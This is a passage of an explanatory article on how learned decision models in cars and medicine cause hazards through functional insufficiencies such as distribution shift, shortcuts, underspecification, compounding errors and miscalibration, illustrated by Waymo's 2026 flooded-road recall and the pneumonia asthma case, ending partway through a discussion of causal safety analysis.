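# Insufficiencies in learned decision models: how they produce hazardous outputs, and how safety analysts find and bound them

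## How a learned decision model can be dangerous when nothing is broken

A decision model is the part of an AI system that turns a description of a situation into a choice, a prediction or a recommendation. In a driverless car, it takes in sensor data and outputs a path and a speed. In a hospital, it may take in a scan and recommend calling the patient back. Engineers now usually train such models on data instead of writing the rules by hand. A learned model can contribute to an accident even when every component works as its builders intended and the code contains no errors, because the model is not good enough for the situation at hand. Safety engineers call this weakness a functional insufficiency. The term comes from the car industry, but the same weakness occurs in aviation, medicine and other fields that use learned models.

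### Training, testing and use

Building a model usually starts with examples. For a pedestrian detector, people collect many camera images and mark where the pedestrians are. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at arbitrary values. A training program runs the examples through the function, measures how far each output is from the marked answer, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the average error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. Another method, reinforcement learning, needs no marked answers. The program instead tries actions, often in a simulator, and adjusts the weights according to a score for the results.

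Engineers hold some examples out of training, using one portion, the validation set, to compare versions of the model during development and another, the test set, to estimate how often the finished model errs. If it gets 20 of 10,000 test images wrong, the estimated error rate is 0.2 percent. They use separate examples because a model can fit accidental details of its training examples, in which case it would score well on those and badly on others. After testing, the engineers typically freeze the weights and install the model, which then computes outputs for inputs that nobody has checked in advance.

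Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, gave safety engineers reasons to be cautious about such an estimate. Any error rate above zero means that the model will sometimes fail. The estimate has only a statistical guarantee, and even an exact estimate may differ from the system's actual error rate over a finite period of use. Training examples also cover only part of what the system can encounter, and because dangerous situations are often rare, even a representative set may contain few of them. Flooded roads are presumably one of these rare situations.

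Conventional safety engineering relies on a written specification. Engineers state what a component must do, break that into detailed requirements and check the code against each one, so that an assessor can trace the finished behaviour back to the hazards it should prevent. Salay and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, argued that this process fails for a learned component because a training set replaces the specification, and a set of examples is necessarily incomplete. Training does not count as a check either, because it works by fitting the model to those examples.

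Engineers can write part of the missing specification. They can require that the component identify pedestrians, state which kinds of images the training set must include, and add partial rules, for instance that nothing over nine feet tall is a pedestrian. But they may be unable to define fully what makes a patch of an image a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues allowed that such tasks may be "inherently unspecifiable". Rules capture human categories like this one only partly, and examples have to supply the rest, which is one reason to use machine learning.

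Errors are even harder to define when a model chooses an action. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, a paper on safety analysis for automated driving, pointed out that engineers can compare a perception component's output with ground truth, meaning what was really in front of the car, but that prediction and planning have no ground truth. Engineers can judge a planned manoeuvre only by its quality or by its distance from a desired policy, and if nobody has specified a policy for the situation, it is unclear what would count as an error.

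### Faults and functional insufficiencies

Two standards cover different parts of the safety of vehicle electronics. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means protection against hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. An electrical disturbance might flip one bit in the memory that holds a model's weights, or a programmer might enter a distance in feet where the rest of the program expects metres. In both cases the system deviates from its design, and the repair is to make it match the design again. Such faults can occur inside a neural network too. Salay and colleagues gave the example of an artificial neuron that randomly changes its connection during operation, which they attributed to the software that runs the network.

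The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", to address hazards that remain in a system free of such faults. The causes listed in its introduction include an inability to perceive the environment correctly, a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, and unexpected behaviour due to a decision-making algorithm. ISO adds that these are particularly relevant to machine learning.

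ISO defines a functional insufficiency as either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, "possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour when certain conditions activate it. One of ISO's examples is an adaptive cruise control whose incomplete rule for following distance leaves the car too close to the vehicle in front. A performance insufficiency is a "limitation of the technical capability" with the same effect, such as a sensor whose range is too short or a processor too slow for its task. Both definitions also cover a system's inability to prevent or detect foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while a hands-free highway assistant steers.

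The same component can have an insufficient specification or insufficient performance. Suppose that a detector recognises obstacles up to 80 metres away and that the car needs 120 metres to stop. If the engineers asked for 80 metres, the detector meets its requirement but the specification is insufficient, and they have to rewrite it. If they asked for 120 metres and the trained detector reaches only 80 in heavy rain, its performance is insufficient, and they have to improve the detector or lower the car's speed.

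The border between insufficiencies and faults is less clear. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults. It treats them separately because the remedies differ and because ISO 26262 is written on the assumption that the intended functionality is safe. Learned models blur the border further. Salay and colleagues, writing five years before ISO 21448 appeared in its present form, counted flaws in a training set among the faults specific to machine learning. Under ISO 21448, a gap in the training set looks more like the source of a performance insufficiency, or, if the training set stands in for the specification, it could equally be called a specification insufficiency. ISO has since issued a separate document on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, and lists ISO 21448 as due for revision. A workable test in the meantime is whether restoring the system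 to its design would remove the danger, which it would not do for a functional insufficiency.

### From insufficiency to harm

An insufficiency can remain in a system for years, known or unknown to the builders, and have no effect until a situation contains a triggering condition. This is ISO's term for the specific condition that initiates the system's reaction. The affected component then produces a wrong output, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. That output, alone or together with wrong outputs from other components, contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. Harm follows if the surroundings make it possible and nobody regains control in time.

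Czarnecki and Kuwajima illustrate the chain with automatic braking. The insufficiency is an object detector that misses too many obstacles. The triggering condition is a stopped vehicle of unusual appearance in bad weather. The detector fails to register the vehicle, which is called a false negative, and the car doesn't brake. There may still be no collision, because the driver may step in if the car has driver assistance, or the vehicle in front may pull away.

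Some conditions of a scene contribute to an error, while others affect whether the error leads to harm. An obstacle's colour may help to hide it from a camera but does not affect whether a failure to brake ends in a crash. Road grip greatly affects the stopping distance, even though it does not change the camera image. An analyst who looks only for situations that seem dangerous to a human driver will therefore miss some of the conditions that trigger errors.

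How long an error lasts also matters. A car can usually make up for a single missed frame by braking harder a moment later, but a detector that keeps missing the obstacle during the approach will cause a collision. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore propose describing dangerous errors as patterns over time, such as the total duration of missed detection. An average error rate over separate test images gives little information about such patterns. Errors can also pass from perception to prediction and on to planning, but a planning component can produce a bad plan even from adequate input.

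### Waymo's flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi with nobody aboard came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's recall notice to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car detected flood water that it might be unable to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. This happened during severe weather in San Antonio, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), and Claims Journal (2026) reported that the water swept the car into a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, stating that on higher speed roadways the vehicle "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane".

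The wording describes a detection followed by an inadequate response. If the perception software had missed the water, the car would have had no reason to slow for it, so the weakness lay at least partly in the decision. Perception may well have contributed, because "potentially untraversable" suggests that the software had no firm estimate of the depth. But a driver who cannot tell how deep the water is should stop, and the software planned to continue slowly.

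In ISO's terms, deep standing water on a fast road was the triggering condition, the plan to proceed was the output insufficiency, and driving into the water was the hazardous behaviour. Waymo named loss of control as the danger in the form, and the vehicle had no passengers at the time.

Waymo did not fill in the form's field for the cause of the defect, so readers cannot tell from the filing whether the engineers had specified slowing as the right response to possible flood water (a specification insufficiency) or had specified a stop that the software failed to deliver (a performance insufficiency). Waymo also did not explain why the problem was confined to higher-speed roads. Perhaps the software weighed the water against the danger of stopping in fast traffic, but this is a guess. Waymo left the same field blank in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on school buses,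 and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on construction zones, but did mention mistaken priorities when describing those defects.

Even the absence of a conventional fault is an inference. Waymo estimated that all the recalled vehicles had the defect and named the whole driving system as the component involved, which is evidence against a random hardware failure in one car. A coding error in shared software would also affect every car, but a functional insufficiency seems more likely because Waymo reported no malfunction and first responded by changing where and when the cars could drive.

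### The operating domain

ISO defines the operational design domain as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". These conditions can include places, times, weather, and the vehicle's own speed and sensing capabilities. Other fields have equivalents, such as the range of patients a diagnostic model is meant for. The general term is operating domain.

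On the day of the San Antonio event, Waymo narrowed this domain as an interim remedy. It used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude more conditions with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required an amended report and noted that the final remedy was still under development.

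Narrowing the domain leaves the insufficiency in place and is meant to keep the system from encountering the triggering condition. That works only if the operator can tell in time that conditions have moved outside the domain. On 20 May an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. Claims Journal reported that the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any alert about possible flash flooding, and Waymo uses those alerts to guide its plans. Waymo told the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* (AJC, 2026) that the alerts are just one input to its weather monitoring, but did not answer the newspaper's question about flooding unrelated to weather, such as from a water main break. By 21 May Waymo had halted service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

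Rachael Knudsen, an AJC videographer, was a passenger in another Waymo car in Atlanta that got stuck three times. She said it drove into one flooded road at normal speed, and later took the lane with more water although cars in the next lane were getting through. If she judged the speed correctly, the car did not slow down for the flooded road, which suggests that detection can fail as well as the response to it. This is one passenger's recollection without sensor records, but it is a reason not to treat the April filing as a complete description of the weakness. Flooding was still a problem in the autumn. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported on 18 November that several cars had been unable to navigate flooded streets during a storm and had caused traffic jams.

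### Acceptable risk and unknown weaknesses

Since no learned model is free of error, developers need a standard for how much risk may remain. ISO calls this an acceptance criterion. It can be qualitative, but in disputes about testing it usually means a numerical limit on failure or harm that the developer must show the system meets. Examples are a maximum number of incidents per hour, or one accident per so many kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. A validation target is the test result that a developer offers as evidence, such as a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

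For a single triggering condition, the expected rate of harm is a product of four factors:

*harm per hour = r × p × e × u*

Here *r* is how often the condition arises per hour of driving, *p* the probability that hazardous behaviour follows, *e* the probability that the surroundings then allow harm, and *u* the probability that nobody regains control. With invented figures, a condition that arises once in 10,000 hours, with *p* at 0.1, *e* at 0.2 and *u* at 0.5, leads to harm once in a million hours. Better training can lower *p*, and a narrower operating domain lowers *r*. Developers can multiply the four values for each known condition, add up the results and compare the total with the acceptance criterion.

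The total leaves out every triggering condition that nobody has thought of. ISO 21448 has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios, and the unknown ones soon arise when a system operates at a large scale. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that it provides over half a million trips a week, so a condition present on one trip in a million would occur about every two weeks. To find and limit weaknesses that nobody has yet seen, some analysts want to trace each weakness to its cause, some to bound the failure rate by testing, some to prove that the system behaves safely, and some to expect failures and contain them.

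## The ways learned decision models fall short

Learned models fall short in several recurring ways. The cases a model handles may differ from its training cases, or it may rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer. The training data may not determine how it behaves in unusual conditions. Small errors may build up over a chain of decisions, competing goals may be weighted wrongly, and the model's confidence may not match its accuracy. These classes overlap, and one accident can involve several, but each has its own mechanism and shows up differently in test results.

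### Distribution shift

A test score is evidence about cases from the same mix as the test set. The usual statistical guarantee rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to fall from the true average. With 10,000 test cases, the measured error rate will be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one at least 95 percent of the time. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that the inequality does not hold when the sample comes from one domain and the model is used in another. A domain here is a mix of inputs together with the rule that gives the correct answer for each.

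Sometimes only the inputs change, which is called covariate shift. For example, a car trained mostly on dry roads may encounter snow. The rule for what counts as a pedestrian stays the same, but the images look different and the training set contained few like them.

Base rates, meaning how common each answer is, can also change. This can make a model's flags less reliable even when the model and the disease stay the same. Suppose a diagnostic model flags 90 percent of sick patients and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy ones. In a specialist clinic where half of 1,000 patients are sick, it flags 450 sick people and 50 healthy ones, so 90 percent of its flags are right. In a screening programme where 10 people in 1,000 are sick, it flags 9 sick people and 99 healthy ones, so only about 8 percent of its flags are right.

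The correct output for a given input can also change. Many cities let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping. If a car moves to a city that bans this without posting a sign at every junction, its camera images may look the same as before, but the correct action is now to wait.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how badly a model can do after such a move. For tasks with two possible answers, and leaving aside sampling error, it reads:

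*new-domain error ≤ old-domain error + ½d + λ*

The quantity *d* measures how far apart the two sets of inputs are for this type of model. Any two models of this type disagree with each other at some rate in each domain, and *d* is twice the largest difference between the two rates for any pair. λ (lambda) is the smallest sum of errors in the two domains that a single model of this type can achieve.

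To prove the bound, let *h* be the trained model and *h\** the best joint model. Wherever *h* is wrong in the new domain, either *h\** is also wrong or the two disagree, so the error of *h* is at most the error of *h\** plus their rate of disagreement. By the definition of *d*, that rate is at most ½*d* higher than in the old domain. In the old domain, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors. The new-domain error of *h* is therefore at most its old-domain error plus ½*d* plus λ, where λ is the sum of the errors of *h\** in the two domains. If the old-domain error is 2 percent, ½*d* is 3 percent and λ is 1 percent, the new-domain error is at most 6 percent.

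Engineers can measure the old-domain error on their test set. They can estimate *d*, the distance between the domains, without knowing any correct answers in the new domain. To do this, they train a second model to tell old inputs from new ones. The worse it does, the closer the domains are. Calculating *d* exactly is usually too hard for a computer, so Ben-David and colleagues approximated it. Using a finite sample also adds a term to the bound, but that term shrinks as the engineers collect more inputs.

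They cannot estimate λ in this way, because it contains the error of *h\** in the new domain, and they cannot count errors without knowing the right answers. If the red-light example is limited to cases in which the car needs to turn right at a red light and the way is clear, the images are the same in both cities, so *d* is zero. A model that is perfect in the old city has an old-domain error of zero, but it is wrong every time in the new city. The bound still holds because λ is 1, since every model that is right in one city is wrong in the other. But the engineers could not have predicted this failure from unlabelled images from the new city, however many they collected.

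Ben-David and colleagues regarded a small λ, the error of the best joint model, as the most relevant case for this kind of adaptation. That is reasonable in their example of a spam filter that moves to a new user, since people mostly agree on what spam is. Later theory has not removed the assumption. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) found the same kinds of term throughout the bounds it covered, and *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) confirmed that there is no guarantee if λ is large. The review also describes bounds with other assumptions, such as that some transformation of the inputs makes each class look alike in both domains, but checking that also seems to require labels.

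Many more methods for adapting models have appeared since then, but Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, judged that they still perform poorly when the new data differ greatly from the training data. A modest number of labelled examples from the new domain can help considerably. When Ben-David and colleagues classified the sentiment of texts, they got better results by adjusting the relative weight of a small new sample and a large old one than by using either sample alone or weighting every example equally.

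### Shortcuts

A model relies on a shortcut when it uses a cue that goes along with the right answer in the training data without being a sound reason for it. The best-known medical example comes from a project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recounted two decades later. Researchers at several institutions wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen one who survived.)

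One of the other methods produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

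Anyone who used this rule to decide on admissions would have sent asthmatics home and denied them the intensive care that made the rule true. Following the model's advice would therefore have caused a distribution shift, because the relation between asthma and death depends on how hospitals treat asthmatics. An ordinary test set would not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatics in it had received the same intensive care and the shortcut would have improved the model's score.

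The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, although nobody could confirm this from the weights, and they knew several ways to correct it. They were concerned about similar patterns they hadn't found. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might then have advised against admitting them. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but let them see and change the weight.

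Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, and fitted a newer kind of model that adds up a separate, visible contribution from each factor and from some pairs of factors. This model also learned the asthma pattern, and it assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspected had the same explanation. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression, so on these data the readable model was no less accurate. That may not carry over to camera images, where each input is a pixel with no meaning of its own that a doctor or driver could check.

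Whether a cue is a shortcut also depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in a talk on the same kind of model, argued that the unrepaired version is good for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatics will die under the care they actually get, and under that care asthma does predict fewer deaths, but a doctor deciding on that care needs to know what would happen without it.

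### Underspecification

Training arrives at one of a vast number of weight settings that would fit the data about equally well. The result depends partly on chance, because the program usually picks the starting weights and the order of the examples at random. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022; first released in 2020) examines the consequences. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Engineers tend to treat such models as interchangeable.

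D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. On the ordinary test set, the models scored 75.9 percent, plus or minus 0.11 percentage points. In stress tests on images with added corruptions, their scores spread much further apart. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten models that read photographs of the retina. On photographs from a camera type missing from the training data, these models differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

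An engineer could not have used the ordinary test results to choose which of the 50 classifiers was most robust to corrupted images. Neither the training data nor the test set contains information about such images, so how a model handles them depends on chance. Training may produce a shortcut with some random seeds but not others.

Newer work suggests that the size of the effect depends on the kind of model and on what researchers measure. *PolyPythias* (2025) covered fifty training runs of language models and found that performance on later tasks was largely stable across seeds. This result supports comparing models by their average scores, but it is weaker evidence about behaviour in unusual conditions, because the tasks were standard benchmarks, and on several of the harder ones no model did better than guessing.

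Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a specific job, seems less stable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reported results for five seeds on two collections of language tasks. On one task, accuracy had a variance of 18.22, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. No seed was best on every task. This differs from what D'Amour and colleagues found because the ordinary scores vary too, so an engineer can at least see the variation and pick a better run.

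*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to examine how variation between random seeds affects comparisons of medical imaging models. If two copies of the same model can differ significantly because of the seed alone, a small lead is poor evidence that one design is better than another, and researchers need a larger lead to claim superiority.

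Underspecification means that the results of a stress test apply only to the set of weights that was tested. If a developer retrains the model to fix a known weakness, the new version may have the same test score but behave differently in conditions unrelated to the fix, so the developer has to run the stress tests again.

### Errors that build up over a chain of decisions

In imitation learning, engineers train a model to copy an expert, such as a skilled driver. They record what the driver saw and did, and fit the model to predict the driver's action from the input. Once the model is driving, however, its own actions determine its next inputs. If it drifts towards the edge of the lane, the recordings contain few examples of how to get back, because a good driver is rarely in that position.

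Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound in imitation learning, and that the upper bound on the total loss grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, where 1 is a mistake. Let ε be the probability that the model's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert meets.

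Up to its first mistake, the model is in the same situations as the expert would have been. The chance that its first mistake comes at a given step is therefore no greater than its error probability at that step. Summed over all the steps, the chance of ever making a first mistake is at most *T*ε. After that mistake the model may be in unfamiliar situations, and in the worst case it gets everything wrong until the end, which costs at most *T*. Multiplying the two gives the bound:

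*expected extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε*

At ten decisions a second, 100 seconds of driving is a task of 1,000 steps. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, a model with an error rate of 0.0001 would average 0.1 mistakes per run, or one in every ten runs. The bound is 100 mistakes per run, a thousand times higher, because it allows for one mistake to spoil all the steps of a run.

The full 100 would require nearly all the errors to fall at the start. If the risk is the same at every step, the first mistake comes on average about halfway through, and the worst case is nearer 50. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cited a theoretical example close to this worst case, from Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before it. A mistake makes all the following items wrong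 until another mistake reverses it. Their formula for this case, with the same error rate and length, gives about 47 expected mistakes.

In most tasks, some mistakes can be corrected, as when a driver who has drifted a little steers back. Ross and colleagues derived a second bound for such tasks. Let *u* be the most that a mistake could still add to the total cost if the expert took over right after it. Over *T* steps, the expected extra cost is then at most *uTε*, where *ε* is now the error rate in the situations that the model itself gets into. If *u* is equivalent to five steps and the error rate is still 0.0001, the bound falls from 100 to 0.5. However, nobody can measure this *ε* from the expert's recordings.

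Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger, a training method that gathers the missing examples. Engineers first train a model on recordings of the expert and let it act. They record the situations it gets into, have the expert mark the right action for each, add these examples to the training set and train again. After enough rounds, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to *T* rather than its square. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in tests on two video games, a kart race and Super Mario Bros. On a real road, the early rounds would be dangerous because an unfinished model has to drive. Experts also find it awkward to say what they would have done in a car they are not controlling.

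Later work has revised the quadratic bound in both directions. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) note in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that in some settings with discrete actions, such as choosing a move in chess or the next word in a sentence, a longer task need not increase the model's error at all. This requires training with a suitable measure of error, such as the log-loss, which penalises a model heavily for giving the expert's choice a low probability.

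A much worse result has been proved for continuous actions, such as a steering angle. A model almost never reproduces an angle exactly, so if every deviation counts as a mistake, ε is close to 1 and the quadratic bound is useless. The size of the deviations matters instead, and small deviations can grow exponentially. A displacement of one millimetre that grows by 5 percent per step reaches 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

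Simchowitz and colleagues showed that a learner copying an expert can make a system unstable even when the system settles by itself after a disturbance and the expert also keeps it steady. The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the recordings. The correction that steadies one destabilizes the other. A learner that did nothing would be safe in both, but it would not be copying the expert. A learner that does copy the expert, and whose response is a smooth, fixed function of the current input, will make one of the two systems unstable.

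Their result has exceptions that matter in practice. Simple copying works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough spread of situations. More complex models can also avoid the problem. The researchers compared several models in a simulation of a system designed to be hard. Simple copying built up errors quickly. A diffusion policy, which samples its action from a learned range of possibilities, did better, and it improved further when it took four or eight actions in a row before reading a new input. Sending no commands did worse at first but ended up ahead of every learned model, because the system was stable on its own. If a system is not stable on its own, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential error growth.

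In response to this result, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studied two remedies, executing actions in blocks and collecting more varied demonstrations. Both are consistent with what Simchowitz and colleagues found. However, a car that executes eight actions at ten per second without using new sensor data cannot react for up to 0.8 seconds if a child steps into the road.

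### Causal confusion

An imitator can also fail when its input contains an effect of the expert's action and it treats that effect as the cause. Researchers call this causal confusion. Suppose that a car's nose dips slightly whenever the driver brakes, which raises the horizon in the camera image. Because a raised horizon and braking almost always occur together in the recordings, a model can predict the driver's braking very well from the horizon alone, without detecting any obstacles.

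Suppose a driver brakes once in every 1,000 frames and holds the brake for 50 of them. A model that brakes whenever the horizon is raised will miss the first of those 50 frames, because the car's nose has not dipped yet, and will brake for one frame too long at the end. It disagrees with the driver in only 2 frames out of 1,000, an error rate of 0.2 percent. When the model drives by itself, nothing makes the nose dip, so it never brakes.

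Causal confusion resembles a shortcut, but the misleading cue comes from the behaviour the model is supposed to produce, so it disappears once the expert is no longer in control. More recordings of the same kind won't help, because they contain the same correlation. DAgger can help, because it produces examples in which an obstacle is ahead, the horizon is level and the expert says to brake. Engineers can also check the model separately on the moments when the expert starts an action, all of which it gets wrong in this example.

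### Wrong weighting of competing goals

A driving model has to make progress, avoid collisions, obey traffic rules and keep passengers comfortable, and these goals often conflict. Developers usually combine them into one score, with a weight for each. The weights determine how much of one goal the model will give up for another, even if nobody has thought of them that way. Suppose a planner loses 1 point for every second of delay and 10,000 points for a collision. It reaches a junction with a blocked view, where waiting for a clear view would take 30 seconds. Going ahead has the better expected score whenever the chance of a collision is below 0.3 percent. If the developers consider one in a million acceptable, the penalty for a collision has to be 30 million points.

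Raising a single weight can create a new hazard. A car with a huge penalty for collisions ahead may brake hard for a plastic bag and be hit from behind. Cars have also shown wrong priorities on real roads, as in Waymo's recalls over school buses and construction zones, and perhaps its recall over flooded roads.

These errors are easy to miss because the model performs well by its own measure. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) puts accurate but hazardous outputs in a separate category. In one example, a drone's collision-avoidance system has learned through reinforcement learning that banking left is a good way to avoid a collision, which is true in some situations. But when two aircraft meet head-on, the rules of the air require both to turn right. If the drone banks left because that action earns the highest reward, and the other pilot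 follows the rules, both aircraft end up on the same side and may collide, killing someone.

This case is invented, and its fault is more an omission than a wrong weight. A rule missing from the score has a weight of zero. Smith and colleagues also list other possible causes, including training data that differ from the situations in use and too little checking before deployment. Their other example of an accurate but hazardous output concerns perception. A lane-keeping system correctly measures its distance from old lane markings that a road crew has removed, and the car drifts into the next lane.

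Wrong weights in the score are a specification insufficiency, since better training would only make the model pursue the flawed score more effectively. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) connects such failures to the semantic gap, the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have written down. The gap arises because the system and its surroundings are complex and because people hand decisions over to machines. A planner has only its score, so it can't fill in unstated priorities by understanding the situation, as a human driver does.

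### Confidence that does not match accuracy

Many models attach a confidence to each output. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right in 90 percent of the cases to which it gives a confidence of 90 percent. If it is right in only 70 percent of them, it is overconfident. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, the analyst groups the cases by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If 600 cases have a confidence of 90 percent and an accuracy of 80 percent, and 400 cases have 60 percent for both, the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 percentage points.

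Neither calibration nor accuracy guarantees the other. In the pneumonia data of Caruana and colleagues, 10.86 percent of the patients died. A model that gave every patient a 10.86 percent risk would be perfectly calibrated on those data and useless for deciding whom to admit.

According to Manchingal and colleagues, neural networks are typically uncalibrated. A network's output probabilities compare the answers on its list only with each other, so it can assign a high probability to one of them even when the input resembles nothing in its training data. The researchers illustrated this with ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because image classifiers tend to get them wrong. A standard network gave high confidence to its wrong answers, while a version designed to represent its own uncertainty gave them lower confidence.

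A single probability has to express two kinds of uncertainty, which is part of the difficulty. The outcome of a fair coin toss is uncertain however much one knows about the coin. Drawing a card from a pack that may have missing cards or extra jokers adds a second kind of uncertainty, ignorance of what is in the pack, which shrinks with each card drawn. A driving model may report 50 percent because a pedestrian's next move really is uncertain, or because the model had no training examples of the scene. Slowing down may be enough in the first case, but in the second the car may be outside its operating domain.

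Overconfidence makes an error more dangerous because other parts of the system rely on the model's confidence score. A planner may brake only if the detector reports an obstacle with at least 60 percent confidence, and a hospital may have doctors review only the scans with low confidence scores. If the model is wrong with high confidence, these safeguards don't trigger.

Developers can correct a model's confidence after training by fitting a curve that converts its raw scores into the rates observed on held-out cases. This works only if the cases in use resemble the held-out ones. For the diagnostic model described earlier, 90 percent confidence in a flag might be accurate in the specialist clinic, but it would be far too high in the screening programme, where 8 percent of the flags are right. The retinal models of D'Amour and colleagues are more troubling, because their calibration on the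 unfamiliar camera depended on the random seed.

Manchingal and colleagues propose replacing the single probability with a richer description, such as a range or a set of probabilities that widens when a model has little relevant data. They report that such models detect unfamiliar inputs better and are better calibrated than the alternatives they compared. Their position paper argues for the approach, and the comparisons use standard image collections, so how much it would help in a moving car is still unknown.

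### Causes and signs

Analysts usually notice the sign first and have to work back to a cause, and several causes can produce the same sign.

| Class | Typical cause | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Inputs, base rates or correct answers differ between training and use | Errors rise at a new site, in a new season or with new patients |
| Shortcut | A cue accompanies the answer in the training data | A factor has an implausible effect, such as asthma lowering risk |
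| Underspecification | Many settings of the weights fit the data equally well | Retrained copies match on the test set and differ under stress |
| Compounding errors | The model's own actions lead it into situations missing from the recordings | Single steps score well but full runs go wrong |
| Causal confusion | The input contains an effect of the expert's action | The model continues actions correctly but starts them late or never |
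| Wrong weighting | The score omits a goal or gives it the wrong weight | The score is high but experts reject the behaviour |
| Miscalibration | Raw scores stand in for probabilities, or conditions have changed | Answers given with 90 percent confidence are right much less often |

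## The view that each weakness must be traced to its cause

Engineers who know why a model fails can fix the failure or guard against it. If a detector misses parked cars in fog, they can add foggy images to its training set, keep the vehicle off the road in fog, or use radar to check the camera. Each remedy depends on knowing that fog is the problem. This is the basic case for systematic safety analysis, in which engineers try to trace every possible failure to a cause.

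ISO 21448 follows this approach, and *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends it to AI systems. ISO/PAS 8800 has separate sections on classes of root cause, safety analysis of datasets and safety analysis of AI systems. Engineers must be able to trace each refined requirement on an AI system to a safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency.

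Burton (2022) argued in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that test results are not enough without an understanding of causes. A learned model's failures cluster around its weaknesses, and nobody can fully describe how often each situation occurs on the road, so even a large sample may give a poor estimate of the failure rate. The estimate would be good if every input were equally likely to produce a failure.

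Suppose a detector misses one car in 10 in fog and one in 10,000 otherwise. If 0.1 percent of the test images are foggy, the measured rate is about one miss in 5,000. If 5 percent are foggy, it is about one in 200. Engineers who don't know about the fog can't tell which figure applies to a new city. Once they know, they can measure the two rates separately and weight them by how often fog occurs in any climate.

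### Forward analysis

Burton's version of the chain from insufficiency to harm starts one step earlier, with the cause of the insufficiency, such as a training set with few wheelchair users. This version, adapted from earlier work on dependable computing, also includes the software that processes the model's outputs, which may compensate for an error before the system acts unsafely. Engineers can break the chain before release by dealing with the cause, or during use by stopping the error from leading to an unsafe action.

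They first have to state what safe behaviour is. Since they cannot list the correct output for every possible input, Burton used a form of contract:

*for every input i, if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds*

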